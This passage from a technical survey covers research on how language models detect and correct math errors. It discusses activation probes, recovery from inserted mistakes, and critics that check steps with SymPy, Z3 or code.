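A model's activations can also contain the correct result when the model writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit additions in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The model made only 3,329 errors in 319,972 sums, and all but one had a wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers trained their probes to predict only that digit. They used 800 sums, with wrong answers heavily overrepresented, and recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result.

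A probe that treated the digit as a point on a straight line failed, but one that placed the ten digits around a circle worked about as well as a small neural network. In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92 percent accuracy. They also predicted the correct digit with over 90 percent accuracy, even though the model often wrote a different one.

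A probe might get the correct digit by doing the addition itself, since the activations also contain the two numbers to be added. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained probes on layer 5, which read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. The probes for the result did well only in much later layers, so having the two numbers was not enough. Still, they think the activations hold partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes learn to refine, and don't claim that the model stores a clean copy.

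The researchers could tell when the model was about to make a mistake, either by comparing the predicted answer with the correct one or by training a single classifier to recognise errors. Most of these detectors were over 90 percent accurate on data where guessing would get 50 percent. In ordinary use they would raise many more false alarms, because the model gets only about 1 in 100 of these sums wrong. Among 1,000 sums, a detector that is 90 percent accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag 9 of the 10 errors, but also 99 correct sums.

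The detectors worked fairly well on word problems. The researchers took GSM8K problems that need only addition, gave them new three-digit numbers, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums were about 85 percent accurate on these steps, close to the 80 to 90 percent that detectors trained on the word problems reached. When Gemma could write its reasoning freely, the best detector reached only 72 percent, so the method depends partly on the equation format.

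Pointing out the wrong step to Gemma rarely led to a correction. One detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps in this test, of which 178 were wrong. The researchers then told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. It corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors, although with most wordings it left all 22 correct steps unchanged. GPT-4 did much better at correcting planted errors, but Gemma was redoing sums it had just got wrong itself, and it mostly got them wrong again.

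These detectors also differ from a critic because they read the activations of the model writing the solution, while a critic usually has only the finished text. The experiment shows that a model can have information about the right answer without using it, but not that the same information is available when the model reads someone else's sum.

### Reasoning models that recover from inserted mistakes

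*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models: Qwen3-4B and versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote only the opening of a train of thought, which contained an arithmetic error. The model under test had to continue as if it had written the opening itself.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The inserted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-32B continued with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and concluded in its reasoning that Janet earns $20. In the answer that followed, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, calculated that 9 eggs were left, and gave $18, without mentioning that its reasoning had reached a different total.

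On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, the R1 models recovered silently in 55 to 78 percent of cases, meaning they reached the right answer without openly correcting the faulty reasoning. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. On harder competition problems, they recovered silently in 41 to 59 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly more often, in 43 percent of the GSM8K cases and 82 percent of the competition problems. It recovered silently in another 20 percent of the GSM8K cases.

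To check whether the models had memorised the answers, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings. Silent recovery stayed common, at 49 percent for Qwen3-4B and 69 to 72 percent for the R1 models. They also hid the question to test whether the models were ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again from the question. The R1 models still recovered in 41 to 67 percent of the GSM8K cases, and Qwen3-4B in 12 percent.

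A model can still redo the calculation when the question is hidden. In the published example, the faulty reasoning contains the 3 and 4 eggs, the starting number 16 and the $2 price, so the model could redo every step from those numbers. Its answer does this, starting with 3 + 4 = 7. The model can write that line by continuing "3 + 4 =" correctly, without noticing that the reasoning had 6.

Phan and colleagues argue that the models do detect the error internally. They compared activations during the final answer in runs that recovered from an inserted error and runs with correct reasoning throughout. The average difference is a direction they call the critique vector. It is associated with words such as "Wait" and "Nope", and adding it to the activations helped the models recover more often. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77 to nearly 90 percent.

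This supports the idea that the models have an internal signal connected with correcting errors, but it is unclear when the signal arises. The researchers averaged the activations over the whole final answer. By the end of that answer, the model has written 7 where its reasoning had 6, so the signal could reflect a contradiction the model detected only after redoing the sum. Consistency heads would respond to such a contradiction, but Phan and colleagues did not look for them. Their largest model is also small compared with the leading commercial systems, and it is not yet known whether large reasoning models check sums the way the four small models do.

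### Why recovery does not make a good critic

Models recover more easily from inserted errors than from their own. When the models reasoned without interference on GSM8K, they reached a correct answer despite faulty reasoning in at most 1.9 percent of all problems, and in only about 5 to 11 percent of the problems where their reasoning was faulty. These models would be unlikely to write 3 + 4 = 6 themselves, so they correct that error when it is inserted and they calculate again. A model that misreads the problem is likely to repeat the resulting mistake when it writes its answer.

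A critic also has a different task from a solver, because it has to say that the given sum is wrong rather than just write the correct one. Phan and colleagues tested the same models on BIG-Bench Mistake, which gives worked solutions to reasoning problems and asks for the wrong step, if there is one. Accuracy was 26 percent for R1-8B and 53 to 55 percent for the other three. These problems include logic as well as arithmetic, so the scores don't measure calculation errors alone. The prompt also told the models not to solve the problem, because strong reasoning models tended to do that instead of looking for the error. This instruction may have discouraged them from redoing the sums. Adding the critique vector raised accuracy by only 1 to 7 percentage points.

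Even redoing a sum may not be enough to catch an error in it. In one case, R1-32B had to judge a solution that correctly simplified 7 + 2 − 4 × (−5) to 7 + 2 + 20 but gave the result as 30 instead of 29. The model accepted the line, then double-checked it with the wrong result in view. It added 7 and 2 to get 9, and wrote that 9 + 20 is 30. With the critique vector added, it got 29 and found the error.

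## Checking a step with code or computer algebra

A program that checks 9 + 20 = 30 first computes 29 and then compares it with the written 30. The 30 therefore cannot influence the sum, as it may have done for R1-32B. The program's check is also unaffected if later lines repeat the wrong number, whereas the four small models mostly missed errors repeated in this way.

Steps with variables need a computer algebra system, which is software that manipulates mathematical expressions by exact rules. The experiments in this section all use SymPy, a free Python library. Checking a step this way means finding a claim in the text, translating it into code, choosing a test, interpreting the outcome and reporting any mismatch.

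### From a written line to a verdict

Finding a claim to check can be difficult because equations serve different purposes. In the plot solution, (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 2x² − x − 15 is a claim that the two sides are equal for every x. Software can test a claimed identity like this without knowing anything about the problem. The equation 2x² − x − 28 = 0 is a condition that only two values of x satisfy, and x = 4 assigns a value. A program that tested conditions and assignments as identities would reject them even in a correct solution.

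*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that picks out identities with fixed rules. It finds equations with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It then discards claims too short to have any content and equations with a single symbol alone on one side, which usually define something or assign a value. It also discards equations whose two sides contain different sets of variables, which removes many conditions, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0.

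In the faulty plot solution, these rules leave only the wrong expansion in step 2 to check. They discard x = 4 because x stands alone, and the other equations because x appears on only one side. But the result depends on how the model writes the solution. If it made the same slip but went directly from (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 13 to 2x² − x − 28 = 0, the program would check neither equation, since x appears on only one side of each. The program could also reject a correct solution that rearranges 2x² + x − 28 = 0 into 2x² = 28 − x, because x is then on both sides and the program would test the equation as an identity.

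A more elaborate checker could solve both conditions in the shortened solution and compare the roots. The equation (x + 3)(2x − 5) = 13 has the roots 3.5 and −4, while 2x² − x − 28 = 0 has the roots 4 and −3.5, so one does not follow from the other. The checker would have to identify which line is supposed to follow from which, and allow for roots that a solver drops on purpose, like the negative one in the plot problem.

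The formulas must then be translated into code, and a translation error can make a correct step fail or a wrong step pass. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that describes how a formula looks but not always what it means. In a(b + 1), for example, a could be a number or a function. In *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) translate models' final answers with SymPy's own LaTeX reader. The reader failed in about 9 percent of cases, and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated those instead. It was given only the final formula and did not judge whether the answer was correct.

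In the program that Elimelech and colleagues built, the test can then end in four ways: the claim holds, it fails, the software cannot evaluate it, or the test runs out of time. Only a failure counts as an error. A step that the software cannot evaluate may be correct, so a checker that treats it as wrong will raise false alarms.

A useful report identifies the line and gives values for which its two sides differ. For step 2 of the plot solution, it could give x = 2, where the left side is −5 and the right side is −9. Anyone can confirm this by hand without trusting the software. The report doesn't need to include the correct line, and finding it may take a different calculation from the one that exposed the error.

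### Arithmetic and simplification

The right test depends on what the step claims.

| Claim in the step | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical result | Exact arithmetic with whole numbers and fractions | The result is right |
| A rewritten formula | Subtract one side from the other and simplify to 0 | The two sides are equal |
| A formula that is slow or hard to simplify | Put random numbers in place of the variables | The two sides are very probably equal |
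| A root of an equation | Put the root back into the equation | The value is a root, but others may be missing |
| An indefinite integral | Differentiate the result and compare it with the integrand | The integral is right, apart from the constant |

For numbers, the main choice is between fractions and decimals. Computers usually store decimals in binary with limited precision, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, and a program that tests for exact equality with 0.3 would reject a correct sum. Fractions avoid this, since 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. However, exact arithmetic is too strict when a solution rounds. It would reject 2/7 = 0.286, which most readers would accept, so the checker should round 2/7 to three decimals before comparing.

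The direct way to check a formula is to subtract one side from the other and simplify. In the plot solution, the correct expansion minus the written one is (2x² + x − 15) − (2x² − x − 15) = 2x, which is not zero for every x, so the step is wrong. This method always gives a definite answer for polynomials, because the software can multiply out all brackets and collect the terms, and two polynomials are equal for every x only if all their coefficients match.

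Two formulas can be equal without looking alike. One reference answer in ASyMOB is ½√x, for which the computer algebra system Mathematica gives e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)). Software can usually match such pairs, but not always. To make problems harder, Shalyt and colleagues inserted complicated expressions that equal 1. SymPy did not recognise two of the five hardest kinds as equal to 1, although several language models solved problems that contained them. Computer algebra systems can also give wrong results, as WolframAlpha did on one limit with three added parameters.

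In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can correctly decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class consists of expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and a variable x using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no program can decide equality for all of these expressions. Software can still settle particular cases and whole classes such as polynomials. But a general checker needs an "undecided" outcome, and failure to simplify a difference to zero is not by itself evidence of an error.

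### Substituting random numbers

A wrong identity is often easy to refute by substituting a number for x, without simplifying. If two formulas are equal for every x, they are equal at any particular x, so one value at which they differ proves the step wrong. But a wrong formula can agree with the right one at some values. In the plot solution, both expansions give −15 at x = 0, so that value doesn't reveal the error. At x = 2, the correct expansion gives −5 and the wrong one gives −9.

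For polynomials, we can calculate how likely such a coincidence is. Suppose the two sides of a claim, f and g, are different polynomials of degree at most d. Their difference h = f − g is then a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. Each root r of h contributes a factor x − r, and more than d such factors would give h a degree higher than d. So h has at most d roots, and f and g agree only at those roots.

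The program draws x uniformly at random from N different values. At most d of them are roots of h, so the two sides agree by chance with probability at most d/N. If the program draws k times independently, a wrong claim passes only if every draw is a root, which has probability at most (d/N)^k.

In the plot example h is 2x, whose only root is 0. The checker can use d = 2 without knowing h, because both sides are quadratic. If it draws from the whole numbers 0 to 999, one draw misses the error with probability at most 2/1000 (the exact figure is 1/1000, the chance of drawing 0). After five draws the bound is (2/1000)^5, or about 3 in 100 trillion.

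The values 0 and 1 are poor choices for checking a step by substitution, though people who check by hand often use them because the arithmetic is easy. Many errors don't change the result at these values. For example, x³ and x² are equal at both, so substituting either value won't reveal that one was written for the other.

The same bound holds for polynomials in several variables, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Here d is the total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term, and the program draws each variable independently from the same N values. The polynomial xy is zero wherever x or y is zero, which is infinitely many points, but a random draw lands on one of them with probability at most 2/N.

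The bound applies to the chance that a given wrong formula passes the test. The chance that a formula is wrong after passing also depends on how often the model makes such errors. In exact arithmetic the test never rejects a true identity, so its only possible mistake is accepting a false one.

Formulas with sines, exponentials or roots have no degree, so the bound doesn't apply to them. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so testing it only at whole numbers can't distinguish it from 0. Software also has to evaluate such functions approximately and allow for rounding. Shalyt and colleagues substitute random numbers five times and accept an answer if it is within 0.002 percent of the reference each time. Such a test can pass an error smaller than its tolerance. It can also pass a false rule like √(x²) = x if the program draws only positive numbers.

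### Roots and integrals

Putting a root back into its equation is a quick test, but it checks only the roots the solution gives. A solver who finds 3.5 for 2x² + x − 28 = 0 and overlooks −4 would still pass. That would not matter in the plot problem, but many problems ask for all solutions.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a model that answered a = 2 to a problem whose correct answer was a = 0 and a = 2. Substitution confirmed the 2 but could not reveal the missing 0. Solving the equation with SymPy and comparing the full solution set with the model's answer exposed the error. This check works only when the software can solve the equation, while substitution only requires evaluating it.

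A checker can use a similar shortcut for integrals by differentiating the claimed result and comparing it with the function under the integral. Differentiation follows mechanical rules, whereas finding an antiderivative can require ingenuity, and some simple functions, such as e^(−x²), have no elementary antiderivative. An example from ASyMOB is ∫x²eˣ dx = eˣ(x² − 2x + 2). The derivative of the right-hand side is eˣ(x² − 2x + 2) + eˣ(2x − 2), which equals x²eˣ. If a model wrote −2 instead of +2 at the end, the derivative would be eˣ(x² − 4), which differs from x²eˣ at every x.

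Differentiating also removes the constant of integration, so two correct antiderivatives that differ by a constant both pass. To allow for the constant when grading indefinite integrals, Shalyt and colleagues check that the model's answer differs from a reference answer by the same amount at five random points. A critic has no reference answer, so differentiation is the more useful test for it.

A checker can test the answer to a definite integral by estimating the integral numerically. Differentiating the answer doesn't help, because it is a number. One of the original ASyMOB problems asks for the integral of eˣ(x − 1) / (x(x + eˣ)) from 1 to 2, and the exact answer is ln((2 + e²)/(2 + 2e)), about 0.233. Comparing a proposed answer with the numerical estimate would expose a wrong sign or factor, and the checker wouldn't need to find the antiderivative.

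### Checking while the model writes

Elimelech and colleagues tested such checks on a model's reasoning as the model wrote it, to keep errors from spreading into later lines. After each new piece of text, their program extracts the finished equations and tests them by substituting numbers. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds and runs on the CPU while the model keeps writing on the GPU.

If a check fails, the program stops the model and deletes everything after the wrong step. It then adds a short message in the model's own voice. The message begins with "Wait" and states that the line above is not correct, what each side equals (−0.193147 and 0.140186 in the published example), and that the model will redo the step. The model continues from there and has to find the correct line itself. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

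The test used 2,700 easy to intermediate ASyMOB problems and three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B, and Google's Gemma-4-12B. Each model answered each problem five times with checks and five times without. The table shows the results. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without checks (%) | 62.4 | 45.2 | 23.4 |
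| Correct answers with checks (%) | 68.0 | 48.2 | 24.8 |
| Answers in which the program intervened (%) | 53.1 | 41.5 | 21.8 |
| Gain among flagged answers (percentage points) | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Tokens per answer without checks | 3,320 | 2,579 | 1,753 |
| Tokens per answer with checks | 3,520 | 2,748 | 1,877 |

Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and the models wrote 6 to 7 percent more tokens. Most of the extra tokens came from reworking the flagged steps, because interventions came so soon after errors that the program deleted an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer.

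The gains came only from answers that the checker flagged. For a fair comparison, Elimelech and colleagues also ran the checker on the finished answers from the runs without checks to find which ones it would have flagged. Among flagged answers, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher with live checks. Among the rest, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern is expected if the correction causes the improvement, because the model receives a message only when a check fails.

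Depending on the model, the checker found a failed equation in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers from the unchecked runs. The other wrong answers had errors in prose, in equations that the rules discard, or in the choice of method. Of the wrong answers the checker flagged, 21 to 51 percent became right when it intervened.

The checker also flagged many answers that were right in the end. Without checks, Qwen3-30B got 37.6 percent of the problems wrong, but the checker flagged at least 53 percent of its answers. Even if it caught 72 percent of the wrong ones, the highest share for any of the three models, those would be only 27 percent of all answers, so about half of the flagged answers, or more, were correct. In some of these, the model probably fixed its own mistake later. In others, the checker may have flagged a correct line, like 2x² = 28 − x in the plot problem. Elimelech and colleagues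 acknowledge that the checker can reject claims that are true under a problem's particular assumptions, but they give no false-alarm rate. Accuracy among flagged answers still rose, so the interruptions did more good than harm.

The checks mostly helped with problems that a model could solve some of the time, since checking a line cannot supply a method that the model doesn't know. For each problem, the researchers used four of the five unchecked answers to measure how reliably the model solved it, and the fifth to measure the effect of checking. About 82 percent of the net gain for Qwen3-30B came from problems it had solved one, two or three times out of four. The number of problems it solved in all five attempts rose from 796 to 958. For the two weaker models, this number hardly changed, going from 428 to 451 for Gemma-4-12B and from 254 to 255 for Qwen3-4B.

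The experiment compared only checked and unchecked runs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the information about the error and how much from being told to stop and think. A third group of runs, with the same message at random points, would have separated the two. Other evidence suggests that rethinking alone does little. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reconsider its solutions to research-level physics problems for one, two or four more rounds. It scored between 26 and 28 percent, against 29 percent for a single attempt. That study used different models and problems from the experiment, though.

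### Two experiments in which checks did not help

Those physics problems come from *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 57 problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. The team had good reason to expect software to help, because the models they tested often dropped minus signs, constants and factors of i, the imaginary unit.

One step from their problems asks for the leading real term of a complicated product when k is small. The k² terms cancel, so the answer is 793a⁴k⁴/180. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini mostly stopped expanding at k². The best attempt expanded to k⁴ but combined the terms incorrectly. When the prompt told the models to write and run SymPy code for this expression, they could produce code that gave the correct result.

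Chung and colleagues then told models to break their calculations into small steps and verify each one with Python code, mostly using SymPy. This caught mistakes in a few easy problems. More often it disrupted the reasoning and led to worse results, and on complicated problems the models struggled to find steps that SymPy could check. The team calls the results unstable and publishes no scores for this trial, so the size of the harm is unknown. They suspect that models have seen few examples of people checking derivations with computer algebra.

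Yin built a more elaborate system around a DeepSeek chat model. The model split a problem into parts and solved them, a SymPy program checked the parts, and the system combined them into an answer. The SymPy program had nine kinds of check and passed all 42 of its own tests. On 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the same model alone got all 20 right every time.

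Yin attributes the result mainly to the way the model split up the problems. Sometimes it gave the verifier the wrong subproblem, so the verifier's check was correct but irrelevant. Sometimes the answer changed when the system combined the parts, which happened after the last check on the steps. In other cases the model had written the condition the verifier tested, so a misunderstanding could affect both the solution and the check.

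The verifier did catch some errors. The model once gave the discriminant of an equation as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4, and corrected it after one round of feedback. After Yin added a check on final answers, the system also corrected an answer that had changed from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. But both mistakes arose in a system that did worse than the model alone, and Yin doesn't report how often the checks raised false alarms.

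### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the models had different amounts of room to improve. A model that gets 20 out of 20 cannot gain from a checker, and any false alarm or badly chosen subproblem can only lower its score. Yin acknowledges this ceiling and says the result does not show that verification can't improve accuracy in general. In the Technion experiment, Qwen3-30B got more than a third of its answers wrong, and it could often solve problems that it got wrong on other attempts.

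Using software to solve problems, rather than to check them, also helps weaker models more. On the full ASyMOB benchmark, code execution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.8 to 35.3 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78.5 to 69.5 percent and o4-mini from 78.1 to 76.1 percent. Shalyt and colleagues think stronger models mostly fail on problems that a simple SymPy call cannot solve. SymPy alone solved 39.2 percent of the benchmark. Checking one line of a solution is much easier for the software than solving the whole problem, so SymPy can still be useful for checking when it cannot find the answer.

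The experiments also differ in who decides what to check. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, fixed rules pick the equations, and the model only has to respond to the checker when an equation fails. The physics team's models had to stop after each calculation, decide whether it was checkable, write code and interpret the output while solving a hard problem. Critics that choose their own tool calls have to make the same decisions, but they don't write the solution at the same time.

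Later work by the same physics group suggests that this separation matters. Gao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 solutions to each problem. A separate agent, running on the same model, then checked the finished solutions step by step, wrote SymPy scripts for 83 percent of the steps, and scored each solution. On the 11 research-level problems, choosing the solution with the best score gave the right answer to 6, compared with 3 when the model scored the solutions by reading them without SymPy. At least one of the 50 solutions was correct for 7 problems, so the SymPy agent's result was close to the maximum of 7.

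SymPy's advantage over reading is three problems out of 11. On the 14 problems one level below, both methods got 10 right. Gao and colleagues also say that part of the gain comes from having a model look at each step again. The result is also hard to compare with the earlier failure, because the model was much stronger and could choose from 50 solutions.

How a checker treats undecided steps also matters. SymPy can handle ordinary algebra, derivatives, integrals and residues, and some limits and approximations. According to Gao and colleagues, it cannot handle the general tensor calculations of relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. Their agent sometimes marked correct steps of this kind as unverifiable and lowered the solution's score. The program in *Catch It Where It Happens* lets the model continue when it cannot evaluate a line. This lowers recall somewhat but avoids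 a source of false alarms, which may be one reason frequent interruptions did not reduce accuracy.

The ASyMOB problems also favoured such a program. They consist of formulas without a story, so a model is unlikely to misread them, and its working contains many explicit equations. Physics depends more on choosing the right definitions and approximations, which a test of single lines cannot assess. The benefit of SymPy also depends on how heavy the calculations are. On 20 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80 percent right with the SymPy agent, no more than when Gao and colleagues took the most common of its 50 answers.

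## Critics that run their own tools

The program that Elimelech and colleagues built uses fixed rules, not a language model, to select the equations it checks. A tool-augmented critic is a language model that can run code, a computer algebra system or a logic solver while it judges a solution. It can check more kinds of claim than a fixed program, but it relies on the model to choose the checks and interpret the results. Gou, Shao and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, CRITIC, in 2023. It lets language models use external tools to critique and correct their own output. Several newer systems specialise in mathematics and divide the work into smaller stages.

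### One check, turn by turn

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, built a critic that judges a solution in three stages. In the planning stage, the prompt instructs the model to list the checks the solution needs without calculating anything. In the second stage, the model goes through the list over several turns. In each turn it restates the step and reasons about it. It then writes a short Python program, marks the step as checked, or ends the analysis because it has found a clear error or finished the list. If the model writes a program, the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model takes another turn on the same step. The model can run at most three programs. In the last stage, it reviews its findings and gives a verdict of true or false.

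For the faulty plot solution, the plan would probably include the expansion in step 2. The critic restates the claim, decides that it needs a calculation, and writes SymPy code to expand the product. It then compares the output with the expansion in the solution, finds that the middle terms differ, and rejects the solution.

The fixed program would also catch this slip, unless the solution skipped the expansion and went straight to the quadratic equation. A critic can recognise that this equation should follow from the previous line and write code to compare the two. It can also consider whether multiplying the sides fits the problem, which depends on the wording, not on calculation.

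A critic can fail in more ways than the fixed program. It may accept step 2 after only reading it, write code that tests a different claim, or misread the output. It may also give different verdicts on the same solution in different runs, and it takes much longer.

Zhang and colleagues run their procedure forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer. The backward pass checks whether the conditions in the problem justify the final answer. In the plot example, an answer of 7 m does not lead back to the stated area, so the backward pass could reject the solution even if the forward pass had missed the wrong sign.

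### Translating the solution first

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) presents MATH-VF, a system in which a model first rewrites the solution in a formal language close to ordinary logical notation. Each line becomes a fact, an assumption, a definition, a theorem or a conclusion, and each conclusion records which earlier lines it depends on. The critic then judges one conclusion at a time and is given only the lines that conclusion needs.

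This shortens the critic's input considerably, because almost every conclusion in their data depended on at most four earlier lines. For a solution with 20 conclusions, the critic would read at most 80 lines in total, compared with 210 if it reread everything up to each conclusion.

The critic can use SymPy for calculations and Z3, a solver from Microsoft, for logic. Z3 checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. To test whether A implies B, the critic uses Z3 to check whether A can be true while B is false. If that is impossible, the implication holds. The critic sends these checks to other agents, also based on language models, which write the code, run the tools and return the results.

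A worked example in the paper shows how this can fail. The critic has to judge whether x² < y whenever f = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1 is negative. It uses SymPy to factorise f, and the result in the example is (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). By this factorisation, f is negative exactly when x² − y + 1 is negative, because 3ˣ + 1 is always positive. The critic then uses Z3 to check whether x² − y + 1 can be negative while x² is at least y. Z3 reports that it cannot, and the critic accepts the claim.

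But the last sign in the factorisation is wrong. The second factor should be x² − y − 1, and the claim is false because at x = 0 and y = 0, f is −2 but x² is not less than y. SymPy factorises this expression correctly, so the error must have come from elsewhere. The wrong factor already appears in the critic's restatement of the premise, before the call to SymPy, so a model may have copied it into the reported output, or Zhou and Zhang may have mistyped the example. In either case, Z3's result was correct for the formula it was given, which contained the sign error.

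MATH-VF judged solutions more accurately than a critic without tools. Zhou and Zhang used DeepSeek-V3 for both and tested them on four models' solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. Depending on which model had written the solutions, the critic without tools judged 87.9 to 90.6 percent of them correctly, and MATH-VF judged 92.4 to 95.7 percent correctly. The largest gain, from 89.5 to 95.7 percent, was on DeepSeek-V3's own solutions. DeepSeek-V3 had solved 89.5 percent of the problems, so a critic that accepted every solution would have done about as well as the one without tools. When the critics had to pick one of eight solutions to each problem, MATH-VF's advantage shrank to between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

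The two critics differ in more than their tools. MATH-VF also translates the solution, cuts the text down to the relevant lines and makes more calls to the model. Zhou and Zhang did not test the translation without SymPy and Z3, so the share of the gain that comes from the tools is unknown.

They also compared MATH-VF with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in worked solutions, the reward model had an average F1 of 78.3, against 74.1 for MATH-VF. The reward model was ten points ahead on grade-school problems from GSM8K, but MATH-VF was slightly ahead on olympiad problems (76.1 against 74.3). Training can therefore make up for a lack of tools, at least on problems like those the model was trained on.

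Zhou and Zhang had models rewrite solutions for Coq, a proof assistant that accepts only complete formal proofs, and fewer than 10 percent of the correct solutions passed. Their own, less strict language allows gaps between lines, which makes the translation easier. But the critic has to judge whether each gap is harmless, so the verdict again depends on a model's judgement.

### What the code adds

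Zhang and colleagues tested their critic with and without code. They trained Qwen3-4B as the critic in two phases. In the first, it learned from 15,000 example checks that had all reached the right verdict. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Over 50,000 cases, the critic earned 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on its reasons or on whether it had run any code.

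For the test, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 128 solutions to each problem. The problems came from MATH500 and China's 2023 university entrance exam, the Gaokao. The critics scored 32, 64 or all 128 of the solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the highest-scored solution had the right answer.

| Critic | MATH500, 32 solutions | 64 | 128 | Gaokao, 32 solutions | 64 | 128 |
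|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one reading | 70.6 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 52.2 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' critic, no code | 73.2 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' critic, with code | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

Running code added between 0.2 and 1.6 points on MATH500, and between 0.5 and 2.6 on the Gaokao questions. In five of the six comparisons, the critic gained more from the stages, the two directions and the training combined than from running code. The paper's headline figure is a gain of 25.2 points over a reward model that scores only whole solutions, but plain Qwen3-4B already beat that model by 18.6 points.

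The comparison with plain Qwen3-4B has two further weaknesses. The plain model was instructed to inspect the given solution and to solve something again only if a small derivation was needed. This discouraged recomputation, so part of the full critic's gain could come from lifting the restriction. The full critic also wrote more than three times as much text (8,349 tokens against 2,560) and took nearly three times as long. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging several checks of the same solution improved their critic's choices, so extra computation helps even without a change in method.

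Code may have had little effect because the critic ran few programs, only 1.6 per solution on average over both passes. The problems may also need few calculations that the model can't do in writing, so the result doesn't show how much code helps when the calculations are heavy.

### Saying what to compute before writing code

A critic that writes its own checking program has to both choose a test and program it. If the program rejects a correct answer, the test could be wrong or the code could have a bug. *AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs. Its critic writes a request that gives the context (such as which letters are variables), the object to compute, and the operation to perform on it. A second agent picks a suitable tool and writes the code, and the critic waits for the result.

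In one example, a chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The critic uses its tool to simplify the actual total minus the proposed one, c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6). The result is c, which is not always zero, so the proposed total is wrong. The correct total is 9c + 6.

The critic built the object from the problem rather than the solution, so this check can also expose a setup error. The check depends on the critic reading the problem correctly.

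When an answer fails its check, another agent tries to revise it. If the answer doesn't change, the system revises the check instead, for example to cover all possible cases instead of just a few. This addresses a fault in Yin's system, whose checks could be correct but irrelevant.

Zou and colleagues tested the system on 170 competition problems with seven model settings from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. They compared it with ProgCo, a 2025 method in which a model checks answers by writing programs, and with a version of ProgCo that also runs the programs in Python and returns the output. They also compared it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without tools. All methods started from the same first answers. The table gives, in percent, the final accuracy for two DeepSeek models that answered without extended reasoning, and the rates at which three methods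 repaired or spoiled answers over all seven settings.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 44.1 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | 50.6 | 53.5 | – | – |
| ProgCo | 51.2 | 44.7 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| ProgCo with Python | 52.9 | 49.4 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| AMTFV | 61.2 | 57.1 | 18.4 | 2.8 |

The comparison between the two versions of ProgCo is the closest to an ablation of the tool. Running the programs added 1.7 points for one model and 4.7 for the other. Over all seven settings, running them corrected more wrong answers but also made slightly more right answers wrong. AMTFV adds the request format, the second agent and the revision of checks all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the larger gain.

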